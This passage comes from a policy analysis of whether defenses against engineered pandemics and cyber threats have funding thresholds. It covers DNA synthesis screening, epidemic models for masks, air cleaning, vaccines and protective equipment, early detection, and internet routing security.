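The Sentinel Bio paper's evidence for ambiguity comes from car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car, which the police switch on after a theft to track the car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarizes a study of American cities by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Other things may have contributed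 to those falls, but Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Less than a tenth of the total benefit went to the people who bought the device or to their insurers. The rest went mostly to other car owners, because any car a thief chose might have had a transmitter.

In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied LoJack in a setting where thieves knew which cars had it. Under an agreement, Ford fitted the hidden device to certain new models sold in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised each model that joined. Using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, he compared theft rates before and after each model joined. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states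 without the program, so nearly a fifth of the reduction was offset by thefts elsewhere. The program therefore harmed some owners without LoJack, who in the United States had benefited from their neighbors' devices.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that hiding which targets are protected changes who benefits from the protection. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument about DNA, and in one respect they count against it. According to IFP, car theft fell sharply in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack. If DNA screening worked the same way, even very patchy coverage would do a lot of good, and there would be no threshold.

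The likely reason for the difference is that car thieves steal many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up. A thief who takes 100 cars in a city where 2% have transmitters has an 87% chance of taking at least one that the police can follow, and that car may lead them to the whole operation. NBER reports that LoJack helped break up 53 workshops for stolen parts in Los Angeles. Someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once, and at 2% coverage would probably never order from a provider that screens.

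In Mexico, about four fifths of the prevented thefts did not move elsewhere, although the weakest-link view predicts that all of them would when thieves can identify the protected cars. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models in the same states and suggests that thieves often wanted parts for a particular model. Displacement could well be greater for DNA, because providers of gene-length DNA sell by mail and many of them can make the same sequence, so a buyer may have little reason to use a particular one.

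Keeping attackers uncertain can conflict with rewarding companies that screen. A public list of responsible providers would help them win customers, but the Sentinel Bio paper opposes such lists because they would also show attackers which providers to avoid. It favors national mandates, under which an attacker has to assume that any provider in the country may screen, even if some break the rules.

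### How much screening there is now

Whether a funder is near the point where returns rise steeply depends on current screening coverage, but the available figures vary widely because they measure different things.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, so by that measure coverage is already 80%. They favor a mandate, and two of them work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, so they had no obvious reason to overstate current coverage.

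Sentinel Bio's target is a share of companies. IFP's guide estimates that roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. It doesn't give the share that now screen, but judges that voluntary screening hasn't reached a critical mass.

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider count of more than 700 known providers worldwide and reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. The higher total probably includes many makers of short strands, since IFP estimates that these are up to five times as numerous as makers of gene-length DNA. Some providers may also screen without advertising it, so the fraction is a lower bound on coverage, but it suggests that there is already considerable ambiguity about which providers screen.

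Stewart claims in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that a majority of companies belong to the IGSC, but that is hard to reconcile with a count of 700 companies. Hovde and colleagues say the consortium represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This fits the other figures better because a few companies are very large, with about four controlling much of the bulk market.

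Coverage measured by orders can differ greatly from coverage measured by companies. Suppose that only four of 200 providers screen, but those four receive 80% of orders. Coverage is then 80% by orders and 2% by companies. In the retry illustration, screening would remove 44% of the risk at 80% coverage, but about 0.5% at 2% coverage.

If attackers choose a provider the way ordinary customers do, the share of orders screened is the right measure of coverage. If they pick from a list at random, the right measure is the share of companies that screen. If they look for a provider that doesn't screen, both figures overstate the protection. Determined attackers presumably behave less like ordinary customers than careless attackers do, so the estimate that 80% of orders already go through screening offers little reassurance. It also doesn't mean that the world has reached Sentinel Bio's target,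 which is also 80% but refers to something much harder to achieve.

These counts don't measure whether the screening works. Researchers test that by red-teaming, or placing trial orders to see whether companies catch them. According to IFP, a 2025 study suggested that many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though other experts strongly disputed its methods. The Sentinel Bio authors helped with one unpublished study and have reviewed the evidence from two others, from 2023 and 2024. They report that these studies support the general conclusion that screening across the industry can't yet stop a determined buyer, and that some companies that claim to screen do it poorly. The researchers have sensibly kept the details private to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders have to take the findings largely on trust.

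Increasing coverage removes less risk when screening is poor. In the illustration, if companies catch only half of the dangerous orders they receive, screening by every provider in the world removes 23% of the risk, slightly more than 50% coverage removes at a 90% catch rate. Coverage and the catch rate enter the formula only as a product, so raising either removes more risk when the other is high. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% removes an extra 3% of the risk at 20% coverage, but an extra 27% at 80% coverage. That supports the Sentinel Bio authors' advice to raise coverage before working on more sophisticated tools, though better tools would become urgent if coverage rose substantially.

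### What the law requires

A law could raise coverage much faster than persuasion. The U.S. government began by attaching a condition to its own research money. Under a framework that the White House science office issued in April 2024, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA from providers that followed the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Providers only had to attest that they screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

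The replacement came on November 5, 2026. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, explains in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
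- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will test both the tools and the suppliers instead of relying on suppliers' claims. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

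In the illustration's terms, the policy should improve effectiveness and make attackers more likely to stop after a refusal. Its effect on coverage is less certain, because it doesn't bind privately funded buyers or suppliers that serve only them. A company with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but it isn't required to. Buyers will also need to know which suppliers have a certificate, so the policy may reveal some of what the Sentinel Bio authors want to keep obscure.

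Biologists who commented on the policy welcomed it with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse.

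Two bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the research (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and is listed as still in committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. As 2026 ends, the United States has a strict rule for federally funded buyers but no general mandate.

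Other governments have been moving towards mandates. According to IFP, as of June 2026 the EU's proposed Biotech Act included screening, the British government had made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand had a bill that would require it. None yet had a mandate in operation.

A national law can also affect companies abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules on who may sell in the US market could spread screening through commercial incentives, without a treaty. Sentinel Bio knows of at least one example, a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants.

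### What a funder's money would buy

Even if the evidence for increasing returns to coverage is reasonably good, the case for giving screening either a large grant or none at all depends on what coverage costs and who pays for it.

Screening costs are modest for most companies. Free software can check sequences, so the larger expense is staff time spent reviewing customers. One study cited by IFP found that human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For a typical gene-length order, which costs $70 to $210, AI assistance would cut the cost of review from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

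Even a small screening cost can keep voluntary coverage low, because the company that pays it gets almost none of the benefit. Gammack observes that a provider that skips screening may win the order. A funder could subsidize screening but would have to keep paying, and companies that see no reason to screen might decline the subsidy. A mandate removes the competitive disadvantage of screening for all the companies it binds at the same time.

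A mandate also shifts most of the cost of screening to companies, their customers and the government. A foundation that helped to bring the law about would pay only for research, drafting and persuasion. A British analysis cited by both IFP and Hovde and colleagues estimates that mandatory screening in the UK would yield £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The ratio is much less certain than it looks, because the estimate of benefits depends on how likely pandemics are and how many of them screening would prevent.

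Spending on persuasion raises the chance that a law will pass. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing, $2 million of policy work would raise this to 40%, and another $2 million would raise it to 45%. The first $2 million then has twice the expected benefit of the second. The funder's returns diminish, even though the returns to coverage increase. Policy work may still achieve nothing below some minimum, such as the salary of one person who knows the subject, but that is a fairly ordinary start-up cost.

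Where providers are located is a bigger obstacle than the price. If every gene-length provider outside China screened and none inside China did, 67% of companies would be screening, short of Sentinel Bio's target. To reach 80%, about two fifths of China's providers would also have to screen. Some already do, and IFP says the leading ones have taken significant steps, but in January 2026 Hovde and colleagues found only one Chinese company that had attested to following the American framework.

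A law in the United States alone looks rather weak by the same measure. It would bind a quarter of gene-length providers, and in the retry illustration, 25% coverage removes 8% of the risk. Adding the EU raises the reduction to 13%, and adding China as well raises it to 33%. These figures are too low as forecasts because they leave out voluntary screening elsewhere and any effect on foreign companies that sell to Americans. But they show that each law makes the next one more valuable. A funder who supports work in only one country may therefore see little benefit until other countries pass laws too, which funding can't guarantee.

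Zakaria and colleagues are more hopeful about the hardest companies to reach. They argue that many providers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments haven't yet considered the matter, and that few are actively opposed. They want policymakers to treat adoption as a matter of degree, with easy first steps, rather than all or nothing. That advice is compatible with increasing returns. If the last gains in coverage are worth the most, cheap ways of bringing in reluctant or distant companies are worth a lot, but only if the large markets have already acted.

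The supporting work costs more than the campaign for a law. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, and the Sentinel Bio authors want five times as many. Two hundred more people at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year. If the OpenAI Foundation's resilience money were split equally, each item in bio-resilience would get about $6.5 million, enough to pay 32 people for a year and enlarge the field by more than half.

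Much of this work also divides into projects that a funder can pay for separately. The projects needed include defining which sequences are dangerous, auditing the companies, and working with the manufacturers of benchtop machines. According to the guide, nobody in the world does the last of these full-time. Other sources of money may take over later. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, for example, began with philanthropic money to classify dangerous sequences and now gets part of its income from members' dues. The US policy should make governments responsible for some of the rest, provided that Congress gives NIST the means.

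Screening therefore has something like a coverage threshold, but it doesn't need a correspondingly large grant. The most valuable step may be a law, which a foundation could support for a few million dollars, and much of the rest depends on foreign governments and commercial pressure. A funder with $130 million could back screening properly and still have most of the money left. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and she would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for natural or deliberate pandemics.

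## Pandemic defenses: which have thresholds

The other preparations Gronvall mentions are used once a dangerous pathogen is spreading. They share a threshold that is better understood than the one in DNA synthesis screening, because it follows from how infections multiply.

### The reproduction number and the size of an epidemic

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic dies out once *R* is below 1. If *R* is 0.8, 1,000 cases lead to 800, then 640, then 512, and the whole chain adds up to about 5,000 cases however large the country is. If *R* is 2, 1,000 cases lead to 2,000, then 4,000, and the epidemic grows until too few people are left to infect.

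The final-size equation gives the share of people, *z*, who catch the disease before an unchecked epidemic ends. Take *R* as it stands at the start, when nobody is immune. If a share *z* of the population eventually becomes infectious, the average person meets *R*·*z* contacts that would infect them. If those contacts fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−*R*·*z*). The people who escape are also the share 1 − *z*, so

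*z* = 1 − exp(−*R*·*z*)

The equation has to be solved by trial and error, which gives these values:

| *R* | Share infected | Infections prevented per 100 people for each 0.1 cut from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | |
| 2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 15.7 |

Equal cuts in *R* are worth more the closer *R* gets to 1, and the last cuts before that point are worth about eleven times as much as the first. Further cuts prevent almost nothing more, so the minimum effective scale is a cut large enough to bring *R* down to 1.

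The early cuts still help. In a country of 100 million people, bringing *R* from 3 to 2 spares 14 million of them an infection. The equation also leaves out timing. A slower epidemic leaves hospitals less crowded and gives vaccine developers longer to work, so partial measures look better than they do in the table. But the equation holds only if a measure stays in place until the epidemic is over. If people take their masks off while most of them are still susceptible, *R* goes back up and many of the infections are delayed rather than prevented.

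### Why pandemic defenses reinforce each other

Masks, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light, which inactivates viruses in the air, each remove a fraction of the transmission that the others leave, so their effects on *R* multiply. Suppose that *R* starts at 3 and each of four measures cuts transmission by 30%.

| Measures in place | *R* | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% |
| One | 2.1 | 82% |
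| Two | 1.47 | 56% |
| Three | 1.03 | 6% |
| Four | 0.72 | 0% |

Although all four measures are equally good, the first one added prevents 12 infections per 100 people and the third prevents 51. A funder who evaluated each measure alone would estimate that it prevents 12 and might reject all four.

So the premise that benefits add up fails here, which favors funding a variety of measures. The threshold applies to *R*, which all the measures act on together, so no single measure has to reach it. The argument for concentration therefore doesn't rule out dividing money between masks and air cleaning, as long as both work on the same outbreak and together bring *R* close to 1. The funder should treat measures against pandemic transmission as one large defense, to be funded fully or not at all, and then look within it for the cheapest proportional cuts in *R*.

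In the expected case, the fourth measure prevents only 6 infections per 100 people. But against a pathogen with an *R* of 4, three measures would leave 49% of people infected, and adding the fourth would bring *R* just below 1. Nobody knows in advance how transmissible an engineered pathogen will be, which is a good reason to buy more measures than the expected case requires.

### Indoor air

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to clean indoor air before an outbreak begins. The most contagious diseases tend to travel through the air, and people spend about 90% of their time indoors. Air cleaning works against unidentified pathogens, including ones that spread before symptoms appear, and it doesn't reveal which threats the defenders fear most. The OpenAI Foundation seems to agree that defenses should be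 broad. Zaremba writes that it will prioritize "pathogen-agnostic" defenses because AI could help people create many different biological threats.

Engineers compare methods of cleaning air by equivalent air changes per hour. A filter or lamp provides ten if it lowers the concentration of live pathogen as much as replacing the room's air with clean air ten times an hour would. Within one room there is no threshold. In a laboratory test that Lerner and colleagues cite, a single air change through a high-grade filter removed 85% of the particles carrying the COVID-19 virus, and seven removed 99.97%. They also cite a review of 20 studies of natural ventilation, mostly modeling studies, all of which found some benefit.

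The effect on a whole population is less certain. *Estimating the population-level effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2024) uses data from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which showed that the chance of infection rose with roughly the square root of the time people spent together. If halving the dose has the same effect as halving the time, doubling the air turnover cuts transmission by about 30%, an estimate the paper calls highly approximate. Each further 30% cut would then require doubling the air turnover again.

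Combining that square-root rule with the final-size equation shows that infections fall almost in a straight line as clean air increases. Suppose *R* is 3 with ordinary ventilation, and the rule holds everywhere that people infect each other. Then doubling the usual supply of clean air lowers the share infected from 94% to 83%, four times the usual supply lowers it to 58%, eight times lowers it to 11%, and nine times ends the epidemic. Each addition equal to the original supply prevents about 12 infections per 100 people. The diminishing returns to air and the increasing returns to lower transmission cancel almost exactly, as the effects of reluctant users and pairs of phones did in the encrypted messaging example. If cost rises in proportion to the air supplied, the number of infections prevented is roughly proportional to the added spending until the epidemic ends.

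A program that reaches only some buildings does less. If a tenth of all infections happen in the buildings it equips, and it prevents 80% of those, *R* falls from 3 to 2.76 and the share of people infected falls from 94% to 92%. If masks and other measures had already lowered *R* to 1.5, the same program would lower the share infected from 58% to 49%.

Reaching many buildings is also very expensive. A commenter on Founders Pledge's *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* quotes an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for upgrading the air in American buildings. The commenter says the figure seems to cover only public buildings, and guesses that less than 10% of transmission happens there. If that guess is even roughly right, a foundation can't reach the threshold by paying for installations. Its money would do more by bringing down prices or establishing which devices work.

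Much about far-UVC remains to be established. It is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that can shine directly on people within regulatory limits, whereas older germicidal lamps have to point above their heads. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested it for six months in Danish care homes with 635 residents. Ten homes carried on as usual, one installed lamps in its common rooms, and one in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections needing hospital treatment, while the home with more lamps had 31% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

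More light should not have been less effective, and Kristensen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of bias or statistical noise. Each treated group had only one home and there was no randomization, so anything else unusual about a home could explain its result. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. The paper cites a randomized trial of older ultraviolet lamps in common rooms that found only 9% fewer acute respiratory infections. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a large randomized trial. A foundation could pay for that trial without reaching any coverage threshold.

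For now, Lerner and colleagues recommend the older lamps mounted high in the room, along with portable air cleaners, in places where people spend much of their day. They consider far-UVC and a disinfectant vapor called triethylene glycol promising but want more evidence on long-term safety and efficacy. The case for diminishing returns within a room is good, but the claim of linear returns across a country is only as reliable as the square-root rule it depends on.

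### Masks for everyone

How many people must wear masks, and how often, to bring *R* down to 1 depends heavily on how much of the virus the masks block. *Slight reduction in SARS-CoV-2 exposure viral load due to masking* simulated 3,000 people who could pass on COVID-19, with *R* starting at about 1.8. When half of people wore masks half of the time, the masks had to block about 90% of the virus to bring *R* down to 1. When three quarters wore them three quarters of the time, blocking 50% was enough. When everyone wore them all the time, blocking 30% was enough, and blocking 50% brought *R* below 0.6.

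*Mask-Ematics* fitted a model to the outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* and put the threshold at 84% of people wearing masks. The threshold would be lower in a town where people mix less than they did on the crowded ship.

Estimates of what masks could do for a country vary widely. *Estimating the population-level effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* predicts that high-filtration masks would cut *R* ninefold in a population like Britain's, which would stop almost any respiratory virus. *Reconciling the efficacy and effectiveness of masking on epidemic outcomes* accounts for the many exposures that masking fails to prevent in practice, and estimates that 70% masking from early in an epidemic would cut infections by about 30% over five years when *R* starts at 2.6. The benefit falls quickly if masking starts after about 0.2% of the community is infected.

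Protection per mask may not always rise with the number of wearers, either. Klimek, Ledebur and Thurner (2024), in *Epidemic modelling suggests that in specific circumstances masks may become more effective*, simulated an epidemic in which people tire of masks and copy their friends. Under some conditions, masks became more effective when fewer of the wearer's contacts had one. The simulation covers special circumstances, but it is a reason not to infer the shape of the curve from the final-size equation alone.

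Mask coverage probably has convex returns up to the point where *R* reaches 1. Spending on a mask stockpile may not, because coverage depends mostly on whether people wear the masks, and a funder may have little influence over that.

### Vaccines and the all-or-nothing plan

A vaccine lowers *R* by leaving fewer people who can be infected. If *R* is 2 before vaccination and half the population becomes immune, each case infects one other person on average and the epidemic can't grow. The threshold coverage is 1 − 1/*R*, which is 50% at an *R* of 2 and 67% at an *R* of 3. Above that threshold, unvaccinated people are mostly safe too, which epidemiologists call herd immunity.

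Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, asked how to divide a limited stockpile between places before an epidemic arrives, so that the fewest people catch the disease. Their simplest case has two populations, of 100,000 and 200,000, with no contact between them. The vaccine protects completely, and nobody takes any other measures. With *R* at 2, the best plan changes as the stockpile grows:

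1. Up to 50,000 doses, all of them go to the smaller population, until it reaches its threshold.
2. The smaller population keeps its 50,000 and further doses go to the larger one.
3. At just under 80,000 doses, by the final-size equation, the plan flips. The larger population gets everything and the smaller one gets nothing.
4. At 100,000 doses the larger population reaches its threshold, and further doses go to the smaller one again. Both are at their thresholds with 150,000.

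A small stockpile should go to the smaller population because each dose covers a larger share of the people there and moves that population further towards its threshold. The doses should go to the larger population instead when it is close enough to its own threshold that reaching it would protect more people. Keeling and Shattock found the same pattern when they added a third population of 400,000. The planner should use the stockpile to bring the largest possible population or combination of populations to its threshold, and give the remaining doses to the smallest of the others.

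This support for concentrating resources looks weaker once we count the cases. Here are several ways to use 100,000 doses when *R* is 2.

| Plan | Cases in the smaller population | Cases in the larger population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 79,700 | 159,400 | 239,000 |
| All doses to the larger population | 79,700 | 0 | 79,700 |
| 50,000 doses to each | 0 | 87,400 | 87,400 |
| Doses shared in proportion to size | 30,300 | 60,600 | 90,900 |
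| All doses to the smaller population | 0 | 159,400 | 159,400 |

The best plan leaves about 80,000 infections, and proportional sharing leaves about 91,000. The difference matters, but sharing still prevents 93% as many infections as the best plan does, and concentrating on the wrong population is far worse than sharing.

Sharing does so well because coverage below the threshold still helps. A dose protects the person who gets it, who at this *R* would otherwise have had an 80% chance of infection, and some of the people that person would have infected. When nobody else has the vaccine, one dose prevents 1.34 infections on average. Just before the threshold, it prevents 2. Averaged over all doses up to the threshold, each dose prevents 1.59. So doses spread as thinly as possible achieve 84% as much as doses concentrated enough to reach the threshold. At other values of *R*, the advantage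 of concentration is never more than about a quarter, compared with nearly fivefold on the steep S-shaped curve used earlier for five defenses.

Even this modest advantage shrinks in more realistic models. Keeling and Shattock let the two populations infect each other, with enough vaccine for 15% of all people. As mixing increased, the best plan quickly switched from favoring the smaller population to favoring the larger one, and then to equal coverage. They also modeled separate populations that each contained an at-risk group, for whom infection was counted as five times as harmful, and a group of high transmitters such as schoolchildren. With vaccine for less than 20% of people, the best plan shared it equally between the at-risk groups in both places. With more vaccine, the best plan again favored one population to some extent, first the high transmitters in the smaller population and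 then those in the larger one.

Randomness also blurs the threshold. *Optimal Vaccination in a Stochastic Epidemic Model of Two Non-Interacting Populations* modeled towns of 500 and 1,000 people, where an outbreak may die out by chance. Returns to vaccination began to diminish well before herd immunity, and the returns curve bent gradually rather than sharply.

Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2015) explained the all-or-nothing pattern mathematically in *Dose-optimal vaccine allocation over multiple populations*. They proved that the protection of unvaccinated people is in general convex and then concave in coverage. They also looked for the coverage that gives the most benefit per dose, which is the minimum effective scale measured in vaccine instead of dollars. This coverage equals the herd immunity threshold if nobody is infected yet, but is lower if the epidemic has already started.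 With *R* at 2 and 1% of people infected, it is about 42% of those still susceptible, compared with about 50% for herd immunity. Once an epidemic has started, a planner who insists on reaching herd immunity in one place before helping another will therefore use too many doses there.

In Duijzer and colleagues' example with three populations and 8,000 doses, the best plan protected 21% more unvaccinated people than proportional sharing did. Both plans vaccinate the same number of people, and including them reduces the advantage to about 6%. The abrupt switches remained when infection between populations was a hundredth as strong as infection within them, but disappeared when it was a tenth as strong. Even then, the smallest stockpiles still did the most good when used in only some of the populations.

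Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*, compared the best plan with every other way of dividing doses between two populations. They reproduced the earlier results, including the stopping point below the herd immunity threshold. They also found that concentrated plans usually won by little, and that proportional sharing matched or beat them in many realistic conditions:

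- when people mixed between the populations, even slightly
- when vaccination started late or went slowly, so that many people had already caught the disease
- when *R* was only 1.2, at every stockpile size they tried.

They warn that concentrating can go badly wrong if planners misjudge *R*. Suppose planners expect an *R* of 2 and give all 100,000 doses to the larger population, but *R* turns out to be 1.5. The smaller population then has about 58,000 cases. Sharing the doses would have covered a third of each population, exactly the threshold at an *R* of 1.5, and prevented an epidemic. If *R* turns out to be 3, concentrating still does better, but only slightly, with 152,000 cases rather than the 159,000 under sharing.

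Knowing *R* also matters when choosing which groups within a population to vaccinate. *Optimal vaccination at high reproductive numbers* (2022) proves that, when herd immunity is out of reach, the best plan for a population of two groups can switch abruptly from vaccinating only the more susceptible group to vaccinating only the less susceptible group as *R* passes a critical value.

The vaccine curve is therefore convex up to a real threshold, and researchers have worked out its shape more thoroughly than that of most defenses, but it gives only a weak reason to concentrate. That reason is even weaker for an engineered pathogen, because a matching vaccine would probably arrive after the epidemic had begun, when sharing does relatively well.

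### Protective equipment for essential workers

A stockpile of good masks for everyone aims to lower *R*, while one for essential workers aims to keep food, power and water available if the epidemic can't be stopped. The threshold for the essential-worker stockpile would be the minimum workforce below which a service fails.

Suppose a power station has 100 trained operators and needs 60 of them on any given day. During a severe pandemic, each operator has a 50% chance of coming to work without protective equipment and a 90% chance with it. If nobody has equipment, the station has a 3% chance of having enough operators. Equipping 25 operators raises that to 54%, and equipping 50 raises it to 99%. Equipping the other 50 would protect them but would hardly affect the electricity supply.

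That is a steep S-shaped curve, so spreading equipment thinly here wastes money. Fifty sets of equipment divided among five such stations would keep an average of 0.6 stations running, while the same fifty divided between two stations would keep about 1.2 running.

Services also depend on each other. A water plant needs electricity, and a power station may need fuel that drivers deliver. If a region can function only when all of its services do, protecting only the power workers in one region and only the water workers in another could leave both regions without either service. It then makes sense to fund protection for a whole region, or for every link in one supply chain, and the curve of benefit against spending at that scale is close to a step.

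Several things would soften the threshold. Operators can ration electricity with rolling blackouts, shops can sell half the usual food, and managers can train replacements or lengthen shifts. Workers also tend to be absent at the same time, because they read the same news and infect each other, which makes the outcome for a given amount of equipment less predictable and the S-curve less steep. Each set of equipment also protects the worker who uses it, even if the service fails.

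There are figures for how many workers count as essential. *Vaccination Schedule under Conditions of Limited Vaccine Production Rate* (Książek, Kapłan and colleagues, 2022) reports a proposed priority list for COVID-19 vaccines in China, with 49.7 million people in its first phase, or about 3.5% of the population. It includes staff in health care, law enforcement, energy, food and transport, as well as some groups less essential to keeping society running, such as students abroad. A funder could use such a list to decide whom to protect first, but it doesn't include the number that sets the threshold, which is how many of these workers could stay at home before a service failed.

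At an assumed $50 for a reusable respirator and spare filters, equipping that many workers would cost about $2.5 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation's resilience money were split evenly, protective equipment would get $6.5 million, enough for 130,000 people. That could cover the key workers of a large city, but only a tiny fraction of those in a whole country. It would be worth spending a small part of the money first to find out the minimum crew each service needs. The S shape is plausible on general grounds, but the location of the threshold is mostly unknown, and a funder who guesses too low could equip half of every crew and still see the service fail.

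### Early detection

Surveillance programs can detect new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater or patient samples, instead of testing for one known virus.

More sampling brings detection forward, but by less each time. Suppose that a program raises the alarm once it has read *k* fragments of the new pathogen, that it reads fragments in proportion to its sampling volume *v* and to the share of people infected, and that infections double every *d* days. If the share infected starts at *p*, detection comes after

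*t* = *d*·log₂(*k* / (*v*·*p*))

days, with *k*, *v* and *p* in matching units. Doubling the volume always brings detection forward by one doubling time. If that is four days, going from one unit of sampling to two saves four days, while going from ten units to eleven saves about half a day. Returns in time are concave from the start, apart from the ordinary start-up cost of a laboratory and people who can interpret its results.

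A program that tests too few patient samples will usually detect an outbreak late rather than miss it altogether. Suppose that 1% of patients at a clinic carry the new pathogen, and doctors will take notice only if at least three samples in one week contain it. The chance of that is 8% with 100 samples a week, 32% with 200, 76% with 400 and 99% with 800, so within any one week the chance of detection follows an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increases. But the epidemic keeps growing, so a clinic that takes only 100 samples a week reaches the same 76% chance two doublings later, when 4% of its patients are infected.

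Adding sites probably has diminishing returns as well. If an outbreak is equally likely to begin in any of 50 cities, each monitored city adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catching it where it starts. But outbreaks spread along travel routes, so the first few sites at major airports and in large cities should detect many outbreaks that begin elsewhere, and later sites should add less.

Outbreak detection can still have a threshold if the response to a warning works well only when it starts early. *Reconciling the efficacy and effectiveness of masking on epidemic outcomes* estimates that, for a disease like COVID-19, masking loses much of its value once about 0.2% of the community is infected. If so, a program that detects the outbreak at 1% is too late for masking to work well. Doubling its sampling brings detection to 0.5%, which is still too late. Five times the original sampling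 brings it to 0.2%, about nine days earlier than before. Each equal increase in sampling gains fewer days than the last, but the number of infections prevented may rise steeply as detection gets close to 0.2%.

Even then, the warning has to come early enough for governments to respond. If they take twelve days to get people into masks, infections will double three times during the delay, so the program would have to detect the outbreak at 0.025%, with forty times the original sampling. Cutting the delay by four days would save as much time as doubling the sampling, and may well be cheaper for a program that is already large. These calculations assume steady exponential growth and leave out false alarms, so they are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to how much sampling a country needs.

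## Cyber defenses, content labels and model safeguards: which have thresholds

Pandemic defenses share a threshold because they all act on *R*. Defenses for computers and online information have no such common quantity, so the shape of each one's returns curve depends on what goes wrong when it is incomplete.

### Secure internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach and by what route. The protocol has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true, so an attacker can announce a false route, attract traffic meant for someone else, and read or discard it.

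One remedy is origin authentication, in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks check announcements against these records (*The Fault in Our Drafts*, 2026). Path validation also checks every network along the route. It seems to have a clear threshold, because a route counts as secure only if every network on it has adopted the system. If networks adopted it at random, a route through four networks would have a 6% chance of being secure at 50% adoption and a 66% chance at 90%.

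*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks to find out how much partial adoption helps. In each attack, one network falsely claimed to be directly connected to the victim, and the study measured the share of other networks that still sent their traffic to the right place. With origin authentication everywhere and no path validation, that share averaged at least 60%, because the false route is one step longer than the true announcement and networks tend to prefer short routes.

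How much path validation adds to that 60% depends mainly on whether networks choose a secure route over a cheaper or shorter insecure one. Lychev and colleagues cite a survey of 100 network operators about this choice, and the table combines the survey results with their simulations.

| How networks rank security | Operators who would do this | Most that path validation could add | Gain for 17 large content providers when about half of networks adopt |
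|---|---|---|---|
| Above both cost and length | 10% | About 40 points | At least 26 points |
| Below cost but above length | 20% | 29 points | At least 9.4 points |
| Below both | 41% | 15 points | At least 4 points |

The gains are small in the lower rows because a network with a secure route will abandon it for a false one that looks cheaper or shorter. When networks didn't put security first, the 13 largest networks and the customers at their edges, together a fifth of the internet, gained less than 0.2 points of protection from adopting.

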